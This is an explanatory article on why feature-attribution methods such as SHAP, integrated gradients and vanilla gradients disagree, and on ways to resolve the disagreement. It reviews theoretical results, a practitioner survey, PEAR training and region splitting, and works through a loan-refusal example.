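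Here are two invented models with income as their only feature and a baseline of 40:

| Model | Output at 30 | Slope near 30 | Output at 40 | IG and SHAP score | Vanilla gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 136 | +5 | 156 | −20 | +5 |
| B | 136 | −5 | 156 | −20 | −5 |

Model B falls near 30 and then rises to 156. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to be 136 − 156 = −20 for both models. Adding other features with separate effects leaves income's score at −20, because the method is linear. More income would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B, but income gets the same score in both.

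Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works for any score and any behaviour near the input, as long as the model can vary freely elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can. Every complete and linear method gives the feature the same score in the constructed model, so IG and SHAP can agree exactly on a score that doesn't determine the direction of the feature's effect.

The theorem applies to rules that turn a score into a yes-or-no answer. If a rule gives the right answer with probability p for one kind of model, its probability of being right for the other kind is at most 1 − p. A coin flip is right with probability 0.5 for both kinds, so no rule can beat it on both. These probabilities are for the least favourable model of each kind, so the theorem doesn't mean that IG and SHAP mislead people half the time in practice.

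Knowing more about the model can also remove the problem. In the bank's linear formula, income has a SHAP value of −50 and is 10 below average, so dividing −50 by −10 recovers the correct slope of +5. The theorem rules out any such recipe that works for every model in a flexible class. It goes further than the no-free-lunch theorem from Han and colleagues because it concerns the area right around the input, whereas theirs only guarantees an error in some neighbourhood.

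Errors can also be common on average. One example is f = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 equally often. The slope is 2a − 1, but a complete method gives a score of 0.36a − 1, the output minus the average baseline output. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for simple curves like this. But their stated condition on the baseline seems incomplete. A single baseline of 0.8 meets it, yet the signs then differ only about 2% of the time, because the baseline is close to the input.

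They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. To find the true effect of a feature, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and IG performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with Gaussian noise sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

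SHAP and IG may have done poorly partly because the experiment treated a higher score as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. In a linear model, this gives the wrong direction whenever the feature's value is below the baseline. No value is below the baseline if the baseline is the feature's minimum, and IG generally did better with the minimum than with the mean. The experiment is still a fair warning, because people read scores this way in practice.

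The vanilla gradient can establish whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, because that is what a derivative measures. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even at this. For larger changes, they suggest testing the model directly. To check whether it responds to a feature, the user tries n random values within a range δ and looks for a change in output larger than ε. If the output never changes faster than L per unit, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

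1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The test never flags a feature that the model ignores. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, testing five values gives a 92% chance of flagging a feature that the model uses. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 evaluations for a chance above 90%, because the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

### How much one explanation reveals about a model

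A gradient doesn't show how far from the input it remains accurate. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study what an explanation adds for someone who knows only the general type of model. They start with all functions of that type that match the model's prediction for the input, then keep those that also match its explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, not just smaller, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

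By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable. A slope of +5 at an income of 30 rules out every function with a different slope there, but the remaining functions can take almost any value at 30.1. SHAP values are also uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

Explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. For example, if the slope changes by at most 0.5 for every extra thousand of income, the applicant's score at an income of 32 must be within 1 point of 146. Günther and colleagues prove that limits on slope and curvature make gradients informative, and that a limit on depth makes SHAP informative for trees. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

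Without such guarantees, they argue, an auditor learns nothing tangible about a complex model from local explanations, and they doubt that current methods can satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. This standard is demanding because it requires an explanation to reveal something about the whole function. An applicant who wants to know the effect of a very small change in income needs only the slope at 30, which the gradient gives exactly.

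## What can be done when the methods disagree?

Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 25 people online about how they choose between conflicting explanations. Thirteen were from universities and 12 from companies, and about half had taken part in the earlier interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations. Each pair came from two of six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, vanilla gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and IG) and explained why a neural network had rated a COMPAS defendant as high-risk. Participants judged how much the two explanations agreed. Unless they saw complete agreement, they also said which one they would rely on, or answered "it depends".

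In 68% of the answers, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure isn't an estimate of how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked the predictions themselves, and the paper contains conflicting accounts of how. According to the main text, they selected explanations with high disagreement, but according to the appendix, they chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would mean the most agreement.

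Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time, but Krishna and colleagues don't explain what these are percentages of. The 66.7% is presumably the share of disagreements in which KernelSHAP was one of the two options, because 38% of the answers were "it depends", which leaves only 62% for all six methods together.

Participants' most common reasons for choosing one method over another were that it had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is particularly risky because someone who always picks the more plausible explanation may discard the one that would have revealed a problem with the model.

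The fourteen participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work had similar habits. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two used a measure of faithfulness. Even faithfulness measures aren't neutral, since methods tend to do best on tests that alter the input in the same way as they do.

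One participant gave a more useful reason for answering "it depends", saying the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the person with a baseline or understand how the model behaved near the input.

### Choosing a method by the question

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by a principle they call model recovery. If the model is linear, a method that fits linear functions should be able to return the model's weights. Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test. IG, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion fail because they return contributions instead of weights.

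This leads to different advice for different types of feature:

| Type of feature | Example | Recommended methods |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | income | Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or IG without the multiplication by the input |
| Binary | owns a home or doesn't | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion |
| Other discrete values | number of earlier loans | None of the eight methods, so the user would have to design one |

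Converting LIME or KernelSHAP scores into slopes would let the methods pass on a linear model, but Han and colleagues still consider them unreliable for continuous features. Suppose a feature adds sin(πx) points to the output and has a value of 1. It adds nothing at either 1 or 0, so switching it on and off has no effect, even though it would add one point at 0.5.

This advice is hard to follow for most real tables, which mix all three types of feature. The principle also favours slopes for continuous features, because it treats an explanation as an approximation of the model around the input. But an applicant who wants to know why they scored below average needs contributions. It makes more sense to decide first whether the question is about slopes or contributions. If it is about slopes, model recovery is a good check on the method, though the user still has to decide how large a neighbourhood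 the slopes should describe.

### Training the model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead. Their training procedure, PEAR, penalizes a neural network when two attribution methods disagree about its predictions. Training minimizes this quantity:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × [μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson]

The first correlation compares the methods' ranks, and the second compares their raw scores. The setting λ determines how much agreement matters relative to accuracy, and μ determines the balance between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign in place of the second minus sign. That plus sign would reward disagreement, so it is probably a misprint.

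PEAR's loss uses the vanilla gradient and IG because training requires differentiable attributions. Ranks aren't differentiable, since they jump when one score overtakes another, so PEAR uses a smooth approximation of them.

On California Housing, a tabular dataset with seven features, PEAR with λ = 0.5 raised the pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and IG from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%.

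The network lost some accuracy in return. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75, the setting for most of the experiments, test accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | PEAR | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

The accuracy lost on California Housing is about half of the network's advantage over a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept any accuracy above the linear model's, since anyone willing to accept less could use the linear model instead. When they used only the Pearson correlation on California Housing, with the same λ, accuracy fell to 80.3%, which fails their standard.

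PEAR also makes the network more linear. The easiest way to bring the gradient at the input closer to the average gradient along IG's line is to make the gradient the same everywhere. To test for linearity, Schwarzschild and colleagues fitted linear functions to the network's output on random planes through three data points. On the Electricity dataset, the fit improved as λ increased.

But linearity doesn't fully explain the gain in agreement. Stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, made the networks similarly linear but hardly improved agreement. This fits the loan example, where the gradient and SHAP disagree about a perfectly linear formula. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't establish what else PEAR changes.

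They also tested whether the methods agree only because their explanations have become uninformative. They added as many random features as there were real ones and counted how often a random feature appeared in the top five. With PEAR, that rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on Electricity. They conclude that PEAR doesn't damage explanations, but the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing. Even 20.4% is far below the 98.5% expected by chance.

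PEAR's main limitation is that it produces a different model. A bank can't use it to explain a refusal that its existing model has already made. The new model also makes different decisions, with about 88 more errors on the 5,159 California Housing test cases. A developer who hasn't deployed a model yet could reasonably accept this, especially since explanations tend to reveal more about simpler models. But higher agreement doesn't show that the explanations are more faithful.

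### Averaging several attributions

One possible compromise is to combine the methods' scores into one list. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite earlier work that did this to make explanations more stable and raise pairwise rank agreement. Whether averaging the scores makes sense depends on why the methods disagree.

If the disagreement comes from sampling error, averaging several runs reduces it. The average of four independent KernelSHAP runs has half the standard deviation of a single run and estimates the same Shapley values.

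If the methods divide the same total differently, their average is at least meaningful. In the three-feature example, averaging the IG scores and the Shapley values gives 8, 3.5 and 4, which still add up to the output of 15.5. This is another reasonable way to divide the interaction, but it is no more correct than the other two.

If the methods measure different things, averaging can destroy the information in both. To put the refused applicant's gradient and SHAP values on a common scale, one could divide each list by the sum of its absolute scores:

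| Feature | Gradient, rescaled | SHAP, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.03 |
| Debt | −0.33 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Years in job | 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.02 |

The averages are all close to zero, as if none of the features mattered. Income and debt also both get positive averages, although their signs are opposite in each original list. Averaging the ranks instead would avoid the cancellation, but income and debt would tie for first place, and the ranks wouldn't show the direction of each feature's effect.

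In the image tests by Xu and colleagues, a simple average did slightly worse than the best single method, so these tests also give little reason to expect an average to beat a well-chosen method.

### Splitting the data into regions

GRANITE, the method from Herbinger and colleagues, searches for regions of inputs within which two explanations agree. It builds a shallow decision tree, choosing each split to reduce the remaining disagreement as much as possible. It recomputes both explanations in each region using only that region's data. This can remove disagreement caused by interactions or dependence between features.

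The main example is a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from ten features, including the hour, the temperature and whether it is a working day. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. The average effect of the hour mixes these two patterns, so it differs from the effect on any particular day. Splitting the data into working and non-working days removes much of this disagreement.

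Herbinger and colleagues measured how much disagreement remained on test data for three kinds of model. For each kind, they compared four pairs of explanations: two pairs for individual predictions and two for the model as a whole. After one level of splits, 21% to 42% of the original disagreement remained. After three levels, which produce up to eight regions, 2% to 16% remained.

Smooth effects are harder to handle because they may require so many regions that the result is difficult to read. GRANITE's memory use also grows with the square of the number of data points, so Herbinger and colleagues used samples of 1,000. Their main experiments didn't include gradient methods or LIME. Regions couldn't resolve the loan example, because the bank's formula has no interactions and choosing different regions doesn't turn a slope in points per thousand dollars into a contribution in points.

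Splitting applicants into regions also changes whom each person is compared with. Suppose one region contained only applicants who were new to their jobs, with an average income of 32, debt of 8 and 2 years in the job. The refused applicant's SHAP values would become −10, +12 and 0. Years in the job would seem irrelevant because everyone in the region has equally few, but they lower this person's score by 30 points compared with the average of all applicants. The regional scores are correct, but a report that gives them also has to describe the region.

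### Reporting the settings

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions should report ten things:

- About the question: the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature and whether the display drops signs, and the baseline.
- About the method: how it represents absent features, its path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and its number of samples or steps with any random seeds.
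- About the evidence: the result of a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and any known weaknesses that apply.

A one-paragraph description of a credit-risk model illustrates this. The output is the probability of default, the features are 14 columns, and exact TreeSHAP uses 1,000 training rows as its baseline. The paragraph also includes the correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, since correlated features are a known difficulty for SHAP.

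Such a report can show where a disagreement comes from, such as a different baseline or output, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist but present no evidence that it helps readers interpret attributions.

When two attributions conflict, some researchers suggest checking the output and the features first, then the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and then the approximation error. A disagreement should count as substantive only if it survives these checks. They also argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods share their settings, including the path from the baseline to the input.

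The condition about paths is too strict. IG and exact Shapley values follow different paths, but they give identical scores for the same baseline if the features don't interact. If their scores differ by more than the approximation error, the model must contain an interaction. Matching scores don't rule out interactions, though, because the two methods score some interactions identically.

### The loan refusal, step by step

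A short procedure can combine these ideas for the refused applicant, who earns 30, owes 5 and has been in the job for 2 years. The applicant scored 136 and needed 150.

The first step is to state the question. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may want to know why their score is lower than other people's, which calls for contributions, or what would raise their score, which calls for slopes, or both.

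The next step is to fix the output and the baseline. The output is the approval score, so a positive contribution always favours the applicant. The baseline could be the average applicant, who scored 156, or the average successful applicant. If the average successful applicant earned 45, owed 20 and had been in the job for 13 years, they would score 184, and the refused applicant's contributions would be −75 for income, +60 for debt and −33 for years in the job. Income would then rank first instead of debt. Both baselines are reasonable, so the loan officer should choose one before looking at the scores and name it in the explanation. The rest of this example uses the average applicant.

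Then convert the scores to the same kind. Multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from the baseline gives a contribution:

| Feature | Gradient | Distance from average | Gradient × distance | SHAP | Total score if this feature were average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +5 | −10 | −50 | −50 | 186 |
| Debt | −4 | −15 | +60 | +60 | 76 |
| Years in job | +3 | −10 | −30 | −30 | 166 |

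The disagreement between the gradient and SHAP disappears. With a curved model, the match would only be approximate. For LIME with binning turned off, the user would first divide each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation to get an ordinary slope. Scores for bins can't be converted this way, so the user would have to rerun LIME with binning turned off.

It is best to compare only features whose scores are clearly apart. The bank's formula has exact scores, but suppose a more complex model had the same Shapley values and KernelSHAP estimated each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The absolute scores of debt and income differ by 10 points, so about 8% of runs would rank income above debt. Those of income and years in the job differ by 20, so fewer than 1% of runs would reverse them. A few repeated runs show which differences are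 reliable, and it is better to report a tie when scores are too close to separate. For text, the variable k from Kamp and colleagues also avoids an arbitrary cut-off.

Finally, the user can change the input and run the model again. The last column of the table shows the result of setting one feature at a time to its average. An average income would raise the score by 50 points, average debt would lower it by 60, and an average time in the job would raise it by 30. These changes match the contributions with the signs reversed, because each change removes the feature's effect. In a model with interactions they wouldn't match exactly, and the user should also try changing features together, using combinations that a real applicant could have.

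The same kind of test shows what would raise the score. The applicant is 14 points short and could close the gap by earning $2,800 more, owing $3,500 less, or spending another four years and eight months in the job. The contributions alone could have misled the applicant about debt, because debt was already the strongest point in the application. Yet paying off most of what remains would be enough to get the loan.
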